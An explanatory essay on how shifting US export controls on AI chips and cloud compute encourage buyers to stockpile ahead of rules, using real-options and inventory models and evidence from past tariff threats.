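# How unstable AI rules shape anticipatory stockpiling of compute and capability

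## What is being stockpiled, and which rules are buyers watching?

Training and running a large AI model takes compute, which means processing power, whether a company owns the chips or rents them from a data centre. American companies, above all Nvidia, design many of the best chips for this. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep the most powerful of these chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American controls.

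A rule like this can change what people do well before it takes effect. A company that expects to lose access to a chip in spring can buy it the autumn before. Front-running means acting before an expected restriction takes effect in order to escape it. One form is stockpiling, in which a buyer acquires more than it currently needs to hold in reserve. Another is training a model sooner than planned. The restriction no longer denies buyers what they have already secured, at least until the reserve runs down or goes out of date. Buyers of AI chips have had plenty of reason to front-run, because the US government has announced its rules months ahead, suspended some, and dropped or reversed others.

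### What a buyer can store

The obvious thing to stockpile is the AI accelerator, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's A100, H100, H20 and H200 come up most often in the rules. A boxed accelerator hardly wears out, but it loses value as newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. BIS's decisions give a rough idea of the pace. BIS put the H100 under licence in October 2022, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider sales to China of the H200 and less advanced chips, including the H100. That shift took a little over three years, though it reflected politics as well as the chips' ageing. Older chips also keep some use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800, a cut-down H100, for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing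 for members of Congress.

Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The value of an HBM stockpile depends on the processors a buyer can pair it with. For a country that can make processors but struggles to make HBM, the stockpile might hold its value longer than finished chips would. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts see HBM as a key chokepoint for Chinese production of accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend chips.

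Chipmaking machines probably keep their value longest of all the hardware. They deposit, etch and print the layers of a chip, and a factory can use them to produce chips long after buying them. Some are also "node-agnostic", meaning they work for both old and advanced generations of chip, so they stay useful after falling behind the frontier. But all these machines need spare parts and servicing, which a later rule can cut off.

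Unlike chips, reserved cloud capacity cannot be stored, because an unused hour of computing is lost. The buyer holds a contract that is good only while the provider may lawfully serve the customer. For years that looked safe, because BIS treated providing computing capacity through the cloud as outside the export regulations. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the exclusion and gave data centres already selling large volumes of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. A long contract signed early therefore protects a buyer much less than stored chips do.

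Buyers also stockpile capability in the form of trained models, downloaded weights and know-how. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds to an input. Copying them costs almost nothing and no later rule can recall a file, but better models keep arriving, so a set of weights may lose most of its edge faster than the chips that trained it. A team that has learned to train large models, by contrast, can apply that skill to the next one. The Congressional Research Service lists staff training and open-source technology among the channels that remain open to China.

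The ordering here rests on how each good works, not on measured resale prices.

### From rumour to savings clause

Buyers usually hear rumours of an American chip rule before it is issued, because officials consult companies, members of Congress introduce bills, and people talk to journalists. Before BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, for example, The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule was coming, citing two people familiar with the process. Buyers can still purchase at this stage, and may even have time to order goods that the factory has not yet made, but the rumour may be wrong about the rule's content or date.

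The notice period, measured from the first public sign of a rule to the day it binds, can be far longer than the official notice BIS gives. Official notice can be very short because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirements that American agencies propose a rule, take public comment and then delay its start. BIS relied on that exemption in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on the day of publication.

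BIS can therefore choose to give long notice, as it did for the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. It published the rule on 15 January 2025 and required compliance from 15 May, 120 days later. In the rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited the Act's demand for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and explained that companies needed time to study the changes and comment on them. The same 120 days let buyers who knew the rule's terms and compliance date buy any goods that sellers had in stock or could finish in time.

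Once a rule takes effect, the exporter needs a licence, and BIS judges each application under a stated policy. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban. Buyers whose suppliers apply while the policy is lenient may obtain goods they could not get a year later.

A savings clause lets transactions already under way finish under the old rule. The one in the Diffusion Rule covered goods that were aboard a carrier on 15 May 2025 under actual orders, provided that the export was complete by 16 June, so an order still in the factory would not have qualified. BIS also sometimes issues general licences, which allow some sales to continue for a time after a control begins. The Congressional Research Service warns that Chinese firms may be able to stockpile chips and tools because BIS's slow rulemaking can give them advance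 notice of controls and general licences then allow further purchases.

BIS can also skip most of these steps by sending orders to individual firms, which gives buyers no published notice period. In 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China required a licence, and it told makers of chip-design software the same about their sales there.

Buyers get another chance to stockpile after a rule takes effect. BIS defines the chips it controls largely by performance, and Nvidia has responded by designing chips that fall just under the threshold, first the A800 and H800 after the October 2022 rule and then the H20 after the October 2023 rule. Anyone buying these chips could reasonably expect BIS to move the threshold again, so each chip would probably be available only for a limited time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*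 (2023) relayed press reports to the law firm's clients that updates should be expected at least once a year.

The Chinese government had secured a kind of insurance even earlier. In 2020, its antitrust approval of Nvidia's purchase of another company, Mellanox, required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs.

### US chip rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS put advanced AI chips, including the A100 and H100, under licence for China, along with certain chipmaking machines.
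- October 2023: BIS redrew its performance thresholds to catch the A800 and H800. It published the text on 25 October as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the rule took effect on 17 November.
- December 2024: BIS extended its controls to HBM and to more chipmaking tools. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that exporters may not supply with controlled goods unless they hold a licence.
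- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: the government halted sales of the H20 to China and then reversed itself in July, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it approved sales on terms that gave it 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, with conditions.
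- November 2026: BIS restricted the use of foreign data centres by Chinese companies and required licences for chips going to five more countries, among them Malaysia and Singapore. It filed the rule on 16 November and the rule took effect on 19 November.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the period since 2022 as an expansion "in fits and starts". That seems fair about the long-run direction, but a buyer deciding what to order this quarter may care more about the irregular timing.

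### The rise and fall of the AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier controls had aimed mainly at China. With the Diffusion Rule, BIS extended licensing to the whole world, partly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany, which BIS largely exempted from licensing. Tier 3 held China, Russia, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo, and BIS would presume denial of license applications for them. Everyone else fell into Tier 2.

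BIS set quotas for Tier 2 countries in total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much calculation a chip can do. Mayer Brown (2025) gives the default allocation as 790 million TPP per country. BIS later described chips of the H200's class as scoring under 21,000 each, so the default quota would cover at least 37,600 of them. A company that BIS approved as a data-centre operator fell outside the national quota and received its own allowance. The rule also controlled the unreleased weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations.

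BIS counted chip exports against the quotas from 1 January 2025, two weeks before it published the rule, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A Tier 2 buyer who rushed in chips during the 120 days would therefore have used up part of the country's later allowance. Rushing could still make sense for a single company, since it would get its chips and other buyers in the country would share the smaller quota.

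BIS presented the scheme as a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability. In the same document it declined to set allocations for future years, because national security needs and the AI industry were still changing.

The roadmap lasted four months, until 13 May 2025, when the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), promised a replacement but gave no date. BIS published no formal repeal, so the text stayed in the regulations, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Exporters had to work out which parts still mattered. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that non-enforcement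 did not cover the licence requirement for chips for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement predated the rule.

BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, eighteen months after disavowing it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". Any company that rushed its orders in early 2025 to get ahead of the rule was preparing for a restriction that never bound it.

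### Two kinds of instability

In some of these episodes, the government announces tighter rules in advance, so buyers know the direction of the change and roughly when it will happen. Examples include the October 2023 rule and the Diffusion Rule as it looked in January 2025. Buyers who need the goods have little reason to wait, except the hope that the government will change its mind.

The H20 went from legal to blocked to legal again, at a price, within about four months. A buyer facing such a rule has to consider that it may loosen as well as tighten. Economists call this doubt about future rules policy uncertainty, and they distinguish it from the average rule that people expect. An announced tightening moves that average, while a rule that swings both ways may leave it unchanged but widen the range of possible outcomes around it.

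The Affiliates Rule shows how one kind can turn into the other. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) reports that the Treasury Secretary announced a one-year suspension in a Fox Business interview on 30 October. BIS then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and later moved its return to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Affiliates that would lose access to American goods now have a published deadline for buying them, as with any announced tightening, but this deadline has already moved once.

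Buyers also have to watch bodies other than BIS. BIS (2026) stated in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule. In Congress, the House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences, tracking chips after sale and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). For buyers, the Senate bills are still at the rumour stage.

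## When does it pay to buy before a rule changes, and when to wait?

A buyer who hears that a rule may tighten can order at once or wait until the government decides. Economists developed the theory of this choice with investments like machine tools and canals in mind, and they usually advise waiting. The threat of a ban can make buying early the better choice, but only if the ban is likely enough. How likely it must be depends on the good and the buyer.

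### Why uncertainty usually argues for delay

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, assumed that an investor cannot undo a purchase and that news about its value keeps arriving. In each period the investor either commits or waits. Waiting has a cost, such as the output a machine would have produced in the meantime, but it lets the investor make the next decision with more information. Bernanke concluded that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

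A company can buy a chip for 100 now or wait a year, when the chip will be worth either 160 or 60 with equal chance, depending, say, on whether the service the company plans to run on it finds customers. For simplicity, this example assumes that the chip earns nothing before then, its price stays at 100 and interest is zero. The chip's average value is 110, so buying now yields an average profit of 10. Waiting and buying only in the good case yields 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average. Waiting is therefore better by 20, even though buying now is profitable on average. Bernanke's rule gives the same 20, because buying now carries an even chance of losing 40, which is an average loss of 20.

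The gap of 20 does not depend on how much the good chip is worth. If it were worth 200 instead of 160, buying now would yield 30 and waiting 50, and the gap would still be 20. If the bad chip were worth 40 instead of 60, the gap would grow to 30. The chance of good news is no reason to wait, because someone who waits can still buy after hearing it. Waiting helps by letting the buyer avoid a loss if the news is bad. Yishay Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, credits the 1983 article with this "bad news principle".

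Economists call the right to buy later, without any duty to do so, a real option, by analogy with options on shares. In the example the option is worth 30, and anyone who buys today gives it up, so the full cost of buying early is the price of the chip plus 30.

The option to wait can be worth a lot. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986), McDonald and Siegel let a project's value change randomly and continuously instead of settling after one year. If the value has no tendency to grow, interest is 2% and yearly changes have a variance of 0.02 (a typical swing of about 14%, milder than the stock market's), a firm should wait until the value is twice the cost. When the cost also changes, the firm should watch the ratio of value to cost. That suits chips, whose price and usefulness both fall as better ones arrive. Bernanke considered a similar case, in which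 a firm must decide whether to buy the current generation of computers or wait for a better and cheaper one.

How long an investor should wait also depends on whether the uncertainty will clear up. Bernanke imagined an energy-importing country facing a new cartel of exporters that may or may not last. Its investors can build energy-intensive machines, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which pay best if it survives. Both kinds earn a positive return whatever happens, while idle resources earn nothing, but investors may still stop building for a while because they might build the wrong kind. If the cartel survives long enough to look permanent, they put everything they have saved into energy-saving machines at once. A Chinese data centre choosing between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's faces a comparable problem whenever US chip rules might change. But Bernanke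 added that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon. If chip rules could change at any time and will be no clearer next year, buyers gain little by waiting.

Even without a ban, waiting is not always better. Caballero's *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* cites work by Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel in which greater price uncertainty leads competitive firms to invest more. They assume that cutting capacity is no harder than adding it. Because a firm can adjust its output, it gains more when the price rises than it loses when the price falls by the same amount, so wider price swings raise the average return on its equipment. A company that rents out computing power might be in this position if it can resell its chips easily.

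### How a possible ban changes the sum

This assumes that the buyer will still be allowed to buy next year. If the government may instead bar the purchase with probability *q*, regardless of what the chip turns out to be worth, waiting yields 30(1 − *q*), while buying now still yields 10. Buying now is better when *q* exceeds 2/3.

In Bernanke's terms, the ban adds to the cost of delay. A buyer who waits loses an average profit of 30 if the ban comes, so waiting costs 30*q*, and buying early pays only if this exceeds the 20 that waiting saves. The good case now affects the decision, because a buyer who waits can't profit from it if the ban comes. If the good chip were worth 200, waiting would cost 50*q*, and the threshold for *q* would drop to 2/5.

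With a threshold of 2/3, a buyer who thinks a ban is slightly more likely than not should still wait. Several changes make the example more like a real chip purchase.

- Scarcity. A ban makes the chips already inside the country harder to replace. If it raises the good-case value of a chip already held from 160 to 220, buying now yields 10 + 30*q* and the threshold falls to 1/3.
- Storage and ageing. If holding the chip for a year costs 5, buying now yields only 5. Without the scarcity gain, the threshold rises to 5/6, and with it the threshold is 5/12.
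- Use in the meantime. If the chip earns 15 during the first year, buying now yields 25 and the threshold is 1/6. A buyer who can earn more than 20 should buy now even if there is no chance of a ban.
- A ban aimed at useful chips. Governments have little reason to ban a chip that turns out to be useless. If the ban comes only in the good case, waiting yields 30 − 60*q*, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

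*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) treats a purchase as involving two options, one to buy more later and one to sell. It shows that the option to buy more later generally weakens the incentive to invest now, and the option to sell strengthens it. A coming ban on purchases removes the option to buy more later, so it speeds up buying. A coming ban on resale would slow buying down by removing the option to sell.

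Suppose the owner of a disappointing chip could sell it for 80 instead of using it for 60. Buying now would yield 20, and the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Bernanke was sceptical that second-hand markets help much, because news that is bad for one owner is usually bad for the others, which lowers the resale price. He made an exception for cases where owners disagree about what counts as bad news. Chip bans may create such cases, since a company that has lost interest in training models can sell to a rival that no longer has a legal supplier.

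A rule can also affect goods already sold. If a ban cut off repairs and software updates, a chip bought earlier might be worth only 130 in the good case instead of 160. Buying now would then yield 10 − 15*q*, which is less than 30(1 − *q*) for every possible *q*, so buying early to escape that ban would never pay. The same is true of a cloud contract that the provider must cancel when the rule changes, unless the customer has already got enough use out of it.

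| Case | Buy now | Wait | Buying now wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban possible | 10 | 30 | never |
| Ban with probability *q* | 10 | 30(1 − *q*) | *q* > 2/3 |
| Ban raises good-case value of a held chip to 220 | 10 + 30*q* | 30(1 − *q*) | *q* > 1/3 |
| Storage and ageing cost 5 | 5 | 30(1 − *q*) | *q* > 5/6 |
| Both scarcity and storage | 5 + 30*q* | 30(1 − *q*) | *q* > 5/12 |
| Owner can sell a bad chip for 80 | 20 | 30(1 − *q*) | *q* > 1/3 |
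| Ban lowers good-case value of a held chip to 130 | 10 − 15*q* | 30(1 − *q*) | never |

The example lets the buyer wait only one year. McDonald and Siegel analyzed the case where the buyer can wait indefinitely but faces a constant risk that the project's value will drop to zero. Under a ban, the chip keeps its value and only the right to buy disappears, but the result is the same for someone still waiting. They noted that their calculation is just like valuing an opportunity with an unknown expiry date. The risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With a 10% yearly chance of expiry and the other figures as before, their formula says the firm should invest once the project is worth about 1.33 times its cost, down from 2 times. Even a modest risk can therefore matter a lot to a patient buyer, who faces it again every year.

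A known deadline has a stronger effect. On the last day, the option to wait is worth nothing, so a firm should buy whenever the value exceeds the cost. A chip buyer who required a value of twice the cost when the rules looked permanent might accept slightly more than the cost in the final week. Buyers who were holding off for different reasons can then all order at once.

Tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then jump, so firms form a view of how likely the next jump is. In the model in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1994), this kind of uncertainty speeds up investment, while ordinary price uncertainty delays it. Export controls also change in jumps, which is a reason to be careful with the general claim that unstable policy makes firms hold back.

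### Why an expected loosening favours waiting

When buyers expect a rule to loosen, almost every consideration favours waiting. They do not risk losing the chance to buy, so they lose only the use of the chip in the meantime. They may also get a better chip, or the same chip without a middleman's premium or a burdensome licence condition. A chip bought today can also lose value when the rule loosens, because its price may include a scarcity premium that disappears once others can buy freely. Someone who pays that premium just before the rule changes is in the same position as the buyer with the chip worth 60.

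The exception is a loosening that buyers do not expect to last. They should wait until it happens, but then they face the threat of a new ban, and the calculations above apply again. If a government alternates between strict and lenient rules, purchases could fall and surge in turn, even if companies' need for compute never changed.

### Expected changes and uncertain ones

Most companies reorder regularly rather than buying everything at once. Each order has a fixed cost, so they hold stock to avoid ordering too often. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, used an inventory model of this kind to study US imports from China in the 1990s, when Congress decided each summer whether Chinese goods would keep their low tariffs.

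In the model, each firm lets its stock run down to a lower limit, then orders enough to return to an upper limit. Each month it weighs the price of the goods plus a fixed ordering cost against the risk of running short if it waits. The lower limit is above zero because customers' demand is unpredictable and an order takes a month to arrive. Goods also lose a fixed share of their value every month, which limits how much firms stock.

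Alessandria and colleagues then simulated firms that know a 10% tariff may arrive in twelve months. Imports hardly change until the last two or three months, when firms raise both limits, so more of them order and each orders more. Three months ahead, some firms put off an order to combine it with the large one they will place just before the decision and pay the fixed cost once. If the tariff has a 50% chance of arriving, the ratio of stocks to sales peaks at about 35% above normal. Imports slump after the decision because warehouses are full, even though the tariff never arrives in these simulations. Goods that lose value slowly produce a bigger surge and a deeper slump.

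The model can also separate the effect of an expected change from the effect of uncertainty about it, by comparing a large tariff that has a small chance of arriving with a smaller, certain tariff equal to it on average. The peak-to-trough swing in import growth, relative to the tariff at stake, was 0.79 for the certain tariff and 0.62 for the uncertain one. Uncertainty therefore weakened early buying by about a fifth, as some firms held off paying for an extra order they might not need.

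The chip example behaves similarly if the price changes instead of the law. If buyers know that the price will rise from 100 to 120, waiting yields 20 instead of 30. If the price is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the average is still 100, but waiting yields 32.5 because at 50 even a bad chip is worth buying. The expected rise makes buying now more attractive, while uncertainty with the same average price makes waiting slightly more attractive.

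The ratio between the two effects may not carry over to chip bans. Importers in the 1990s saw only a few per cent chance each year of losing the low tariffs, so the expected tariff rise was small. In the model, uncertainty weakens early buying more as the expected rise gets larger, and a ban is more drastic than nearly any tariff. A Chinese company that puts the chance of a ban at one half may therefore hesitate more than the importers did, although it would also lose much more if the ban came.

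### What happens to the price

So far the seller's price has not responded to rumours. But when people can store and resell a good, expected government action changes its price immediately. In *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, Salant and Henderson (1978) wanted to explain why the price of gold since 1968 had repeatedly risen much faster than the rate of interest, for up to eight months at a time, and then fallen sharply. Speculators who foresaw such a rise should have borrowed money to buy gold beforehand, pushing up its price until the easy profit was gone.

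Their explanation was that governments held about 25 times the world's peak yearly production and might sell some of it at any time. A speculator who owns gold under that threat needs compensation for the risk of a collapse. The price today must equal the average of next period's two possible prices, one with a government sale and one without, discounted for interest:

price now = [*a* × price after a sale + (1 − *a*) × price without a sale] ÷ (1 + interest)

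Suppose gold costs 100, interest is 5%, and the chance *a* of a sale in the next period is 20%. A sale would cut the price to 80. For anyone to hold gold, the price must then rise to about 111 if there is no sale. The threat of a sale therefore lowers the price today but makes it rise faster until a sale happens. News that a sale has become more likely causes a sudden drop.

Salant and Henderson accepted that if traders were sure the gold would reach the market soon enough, an announcement of sales would have no effect, because traders would already have priced the sales in. They argued that traders cannot have been sure, since real announcements had set off steep price falls.

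They studied the threat of extra supply, whereas a chip ban threatens to cut supply, so the price effects reverse. Suppose a chip trades at 100 inside China, and there is a 20% chance of a ban within a year that would raise its price to 150. By the same equation, with 5% interest, traders would still be willing to hold the chip if its price without a ban fell to about 94 over the year, because the possible gain from a ban offsets some of the value the chip loses as it ages. News that a ban has become more likely should raise the price at once.

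A higher price also limits stockpiling. The buyer in the earlier example who gains from scarcity should buy early when *q* exceeds 1/3. If the news raises today's price from 100 to 110, and the price will return to 100 if the ban doesn't come, that threshold rises to 1/2. The buyers who gain most are those who order before the price rises or have a long-term contract at the old price.

If the price cannot rise, the stock may run out instead. Salant and Henderson showed that a government that holds the gold price down by selling from its reserves will eventually face a sudden attack, when speculators rush to buy what is left. A supplier with a fixed list price and a limited number of chips before a deadline seems open to a similar run, as does a regulator who hands out a national quota first come, first served.

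### Who should stockpile, what, and when

Most stockpilers are probably companies that depend heavily on the threatened supplier and have no close substitute. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, found a similar pattern in South Korea after Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking chemicals in July 2019. Japan supplied about 94% of Korea's imports of one of them, photoresist, and those purchases rose 92% in the month of the announcement. Japan supplied only about 43% of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports, and Korean purchases from Japan fell 82% as companies turned to other suppliers. The chemicals may differ in other ways too, such as how well they keep, but in Kim's model the initial share from Japan explains most of the difference.

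Company size should also matter. In the inventory model, the cost of stocking up before a possible tariff reduces profits, proportionally more for small importers. Large firms with cheap credit and an existing account with the supplier should therefore do more of the early buying, and some small firms may leave the market. Large firms with an immediate use for chips will buy regardless of what the government does, so the threat of a ban should most affect the timing of purchases by companies that plan to use chips in a year or so.

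In the models, the best goods to stockpile age slowly, work without the seller's continued help and become much scarcer after a ban. Memory chips fit well for a company that can make its own processors. Chipmaking machines fit less well if buyers expect the next rule to stop servicing too, unless they can also stockpile spare parts. Buyers should also prefer chips just below a performance threshold, because the next rule is most likely to restrict those, but less so if they expect a better chip to become legal soon.

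The timing of purchases should depend on how much notice buyers get. If a rule has a published start date, orders should surge shortly before it, while there is still time for delivery. If a rule is threatened without a date, buyers should start earlier and buy smaller amounts over a longer period. An unexpected ban should cause no advance buying. After stockpiling, purchases should slump whether or not the government goes ahead with the rule. If buyers expect a rule to be loosened, purchases should fall beforehand and recover once it has changed.

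The slump after the deadline is probably the most useful of these signs, because demand for AI chips has been growing so fast that a surge beforehand proves little by itself. If companies were only buying ahead, their orders should fall below the earlier trend once the date has passed, while orders for chips that the rule did not threaten should show no such dip. If orders keep climbing where buyers can still get the chips legally, the surge was more likely ordinary growth. Legal orders fall anyway when a ban takes effect, so cases where the threatened rule never took effect are a cleaner test.

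## What happens to trade before a tariff that may never come?

Every summer in the 1990s, US importers faced the threat that Congress would end the low tariffs on Chinese goods. Congress left them in place each year, so any regular surge in imports before the vote and slump after it must have come from the threat. Alessandria and colleagues built their inventory model to explain this case and tested it against monthly trade records.

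### The yearly vote on China

During the Cold War the United States charged non-market economies the tariffs of the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, which were about ten times its ordinary rates on average. Under a 1974 law, the president could give one of these countries the ordinary rates, known as most-favoured-nation status, if it signed a trade agreement and let its citizens emigrate freely. The president could waive the emigration condition for a year at a time. China signed an agreement in 1980, and the yearly waiver was a formality until the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Congress then took up the question every summer until 2000. The House passed legislation to revoke China's status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never passed it.

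The waiver followed nearly the same calendar each year. It expired on 3 July, the president renewed it just beforehand, and Congress had 60 days to object. By the end of August, importers usually knew that the low rates would last until the following July. They also knew how much the tariff on each product could rise. The median possible rise was 31 percentage points, but some products faced less than 5 and others more than 60.

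Alessandria and colleagues used monthly trade data for 1,812 product groups from 1991 to 2007. To separate the effect of the yearly tariff threat from ordinary seasonal changes, they compared US imports from China with three other sets of data. US imports from other countries reflect American seasonal patterns, such as toy orders before Christmas. Chinese exports to the European Union reflect Chinese ones, such as the New Year shutdown. US imports from China after 2000 show the pattern once the threat had ended.

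Imports of products that faced larger possible tariff increases began to grow unusually fast in May, and this growth peaked in June, just before the waiver expired. It turned negative in the autumn and reached its low around December. For the median product, growth over the preceding five months was about 8% higher than expected from the comparisons at the peak and about 8% lower at the trough. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, or about 6% for a product whose tariff might have risen by 10%.

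Trade in products that keep well swung the most. Storage costs are hard to observe, so the economists judged storability by order frequency, reasoning that a good ordered in only a few months of the year must sit in warehouses for the rest. The swing was 72% of the possible tariff for the most storable products and 34% for the least storable. This supports the stockpiling explanation, because general nervousness about trade with China would not have affected storable products more than others.

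### How much risk did importers see?

Nobody recorded what importers expected from the vote, but the tariff at stake, the date and the size of the surge are known. Alessandria and colleagues simulated importers in many industries, assigned each industry the tariff actually at stake, and adjusted the chance of non-renewal until the simulated swing in trade matched the real one. The best match was a chance of about 3.2% a year. Trade responded to the scheduled tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement by 4 to 6 times the tariff change, compared with 0.62 times here. Those cuts were certain and led importers to delay buying, so the two cases differ, but the gap suggests how small importers thought the risk was.

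The estimate ranged from 1.5% to 4.5%, depending on the economists' assumptions about ordering costs and how fast goods lose value. Their year-by-year estimates mostly fit the politics, rising to between 6% and 7% in 1994–96, after Bill Clinton had campaigned on tying China's status to its human rights record. But there was no clear surge in 1991 or 1992, when the House was voting to revoke that status. Alessandria and colleagues think one reason is that the votes in those years stretched over months, so importers had no firm date to buy ahead of. If so, a serious threat with a vague deadline can show up less in the monthly data than a mild threat with a fixed one.

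The expected tariff explains most of the early buying. The economists simulated expected rises of between 1 and 20 percentage points, each produced in several ways. An expected rise of 10 points, for example, could be a 25% chance of a 40-point tariff or a 50% chance of a 20-point tariff. The expected rise and its square accounted for 87% of the differences in import growth just before the decision. Uncertainty accounted for the rest and slightly reduced early buying, as it did when the economists compared a certain tariff with an uncertain one.

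### Why trade can still be lower over the year

Other economists have studied the same threat and concluded that it reduced trade. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) found that once the threat had gone, imports from China grew and American jobs disappeared fastest in the industries where the possible tariff had been largest. It estimated that the threat had reduced trade by 4.8% for each 10% of possible tariff. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) attributed a third of China's later export growth to the end of the uncertainty. Uncertainty seems to reduce investment too. *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty* (Caldara, Iacoviello, Molligo and colleagues, 2019) measured it from newspapers, companies' earnings calls and tariff rates, and found that American firms invested less when it rose.

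These results are consistent with the summer surge because they concern different decisions. Importers typically hold three to four months of stock, so an importer placing an order in May cares about the tariff until roughly September. A factory owner in China who is considering selling to the United States has to recover the cost of finding customers and adapting products, so they care about tariffs over the next five to ten years. A tariff threat therefore gives the importer a reason to order early and the factory owner a reason to put off exporting. The early orders mostly disappear from yearly totals because the summer surge and the winter slump fall close together, while the absence of new exporters reduces trade in every month.

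The cost of stockpiling, which is heaviest for small importers, adds to this. Alessandria and colleagues calculate that preparing for a possible 30% tariff lasting one year would cut an importer's annual profit by 3% to 7%. The monthly effects they find also add up to a net fall in trade over the year, about as large as the fall found in studies of yearly data.

The two kinds of study give different estimates of the risk firms perceived. Handley and Limão's method implies a yearly risk of around 13%, four times the estimate from monthly imports. Alessandria and colleagues suspect that the higher figure reflects other changes in the Chinese economy before and after 2001. It may also include the cost of stockpiling, which deters newcomers even when the risk is small. The monthly estimate seems more reliable for near-term risk, but it provides little evidence of how firms viewed the next decade.

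For compute, the split suggests tracking orders and construction separately, because the same threatened rule could bring forward this quarter's chip orders and delay a decision to build a data centre that depends on ten years of supply.

### Early importing in 2018–19

In 2018 the United States put threatened tariffs into effect. The US Trade Representative, the office that runs American trade negotiations, had opened an investigation of China's technology practices in August 2017, and the government imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in waves starting in July 2018. Tariffs on steel and aluminium also followed an investigation, which began in April 2017.

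Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 listed American companies. Companies began importing more about four quarters before their first tariff increase, which is roughly the time between the opening of an investigation and the tariff. In the last quarter before the increase, affected companies' imports were 8.9% higher and their inventories 2.7% higher than those of other companies. Imports fell sharply after the increase. In the paper's model, fitted to these data, companies draw on the extra stock for three to four quarters.

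Importers in the 1990s started buying only a month or two before a known date. In 2017 they knew tariffs were likely but not when they would come, and they started buying much earlier.

Each tariff announcement also set off a new rush of imports. The largest wave of tariffs covered $188 billion of Chinese goods. Imports of those goods jumped in March 2018, when the president ordered tariffs, and again before the first 10% tariff took effect in September. They jumped a third time in late 2018 because the government had said the rate would rise to 25% on 1 January 2019, though the increase did not come until May. Firms also stockpiled before each possible date for Britain's exit from the European Union.

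Importers did little early buying of the clothing, shoes and televisions in the $99 billion tariff wave of September 2019, apart from the general jump in March 2018. Economists also disagree about how much stockpiling happened overall. Carreras-Valle and Lee note that one earlier study of national trade data found no early rise in imports and another found a moderate one, while a study of American retailers found a lot of stockpiling. Company records probably show more of it because national totals mix affected companies with everyone else.

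Companies also bought the same products from countries that the tariffs did not cover. An importer of small Chinese motors would buy more of them from China and start ordering some from Vietnam. A chip buyer who loses access to Nvidia's accelerators, however, cannot order them from another country if the export control applies there too.

Comparing imports after a tariff with imports in the month before makes the tariff look more effective than it is, because early orders raise imports in that month and full warehouses reduce them in the months that follow. For the 2018–19 tariffs, Carreras-Valle and Lee recover the right long-run figure only by comparing with the period before the investigation opened. Judging a chip control by the drop in sales on the day it took effect would be the same mistake.

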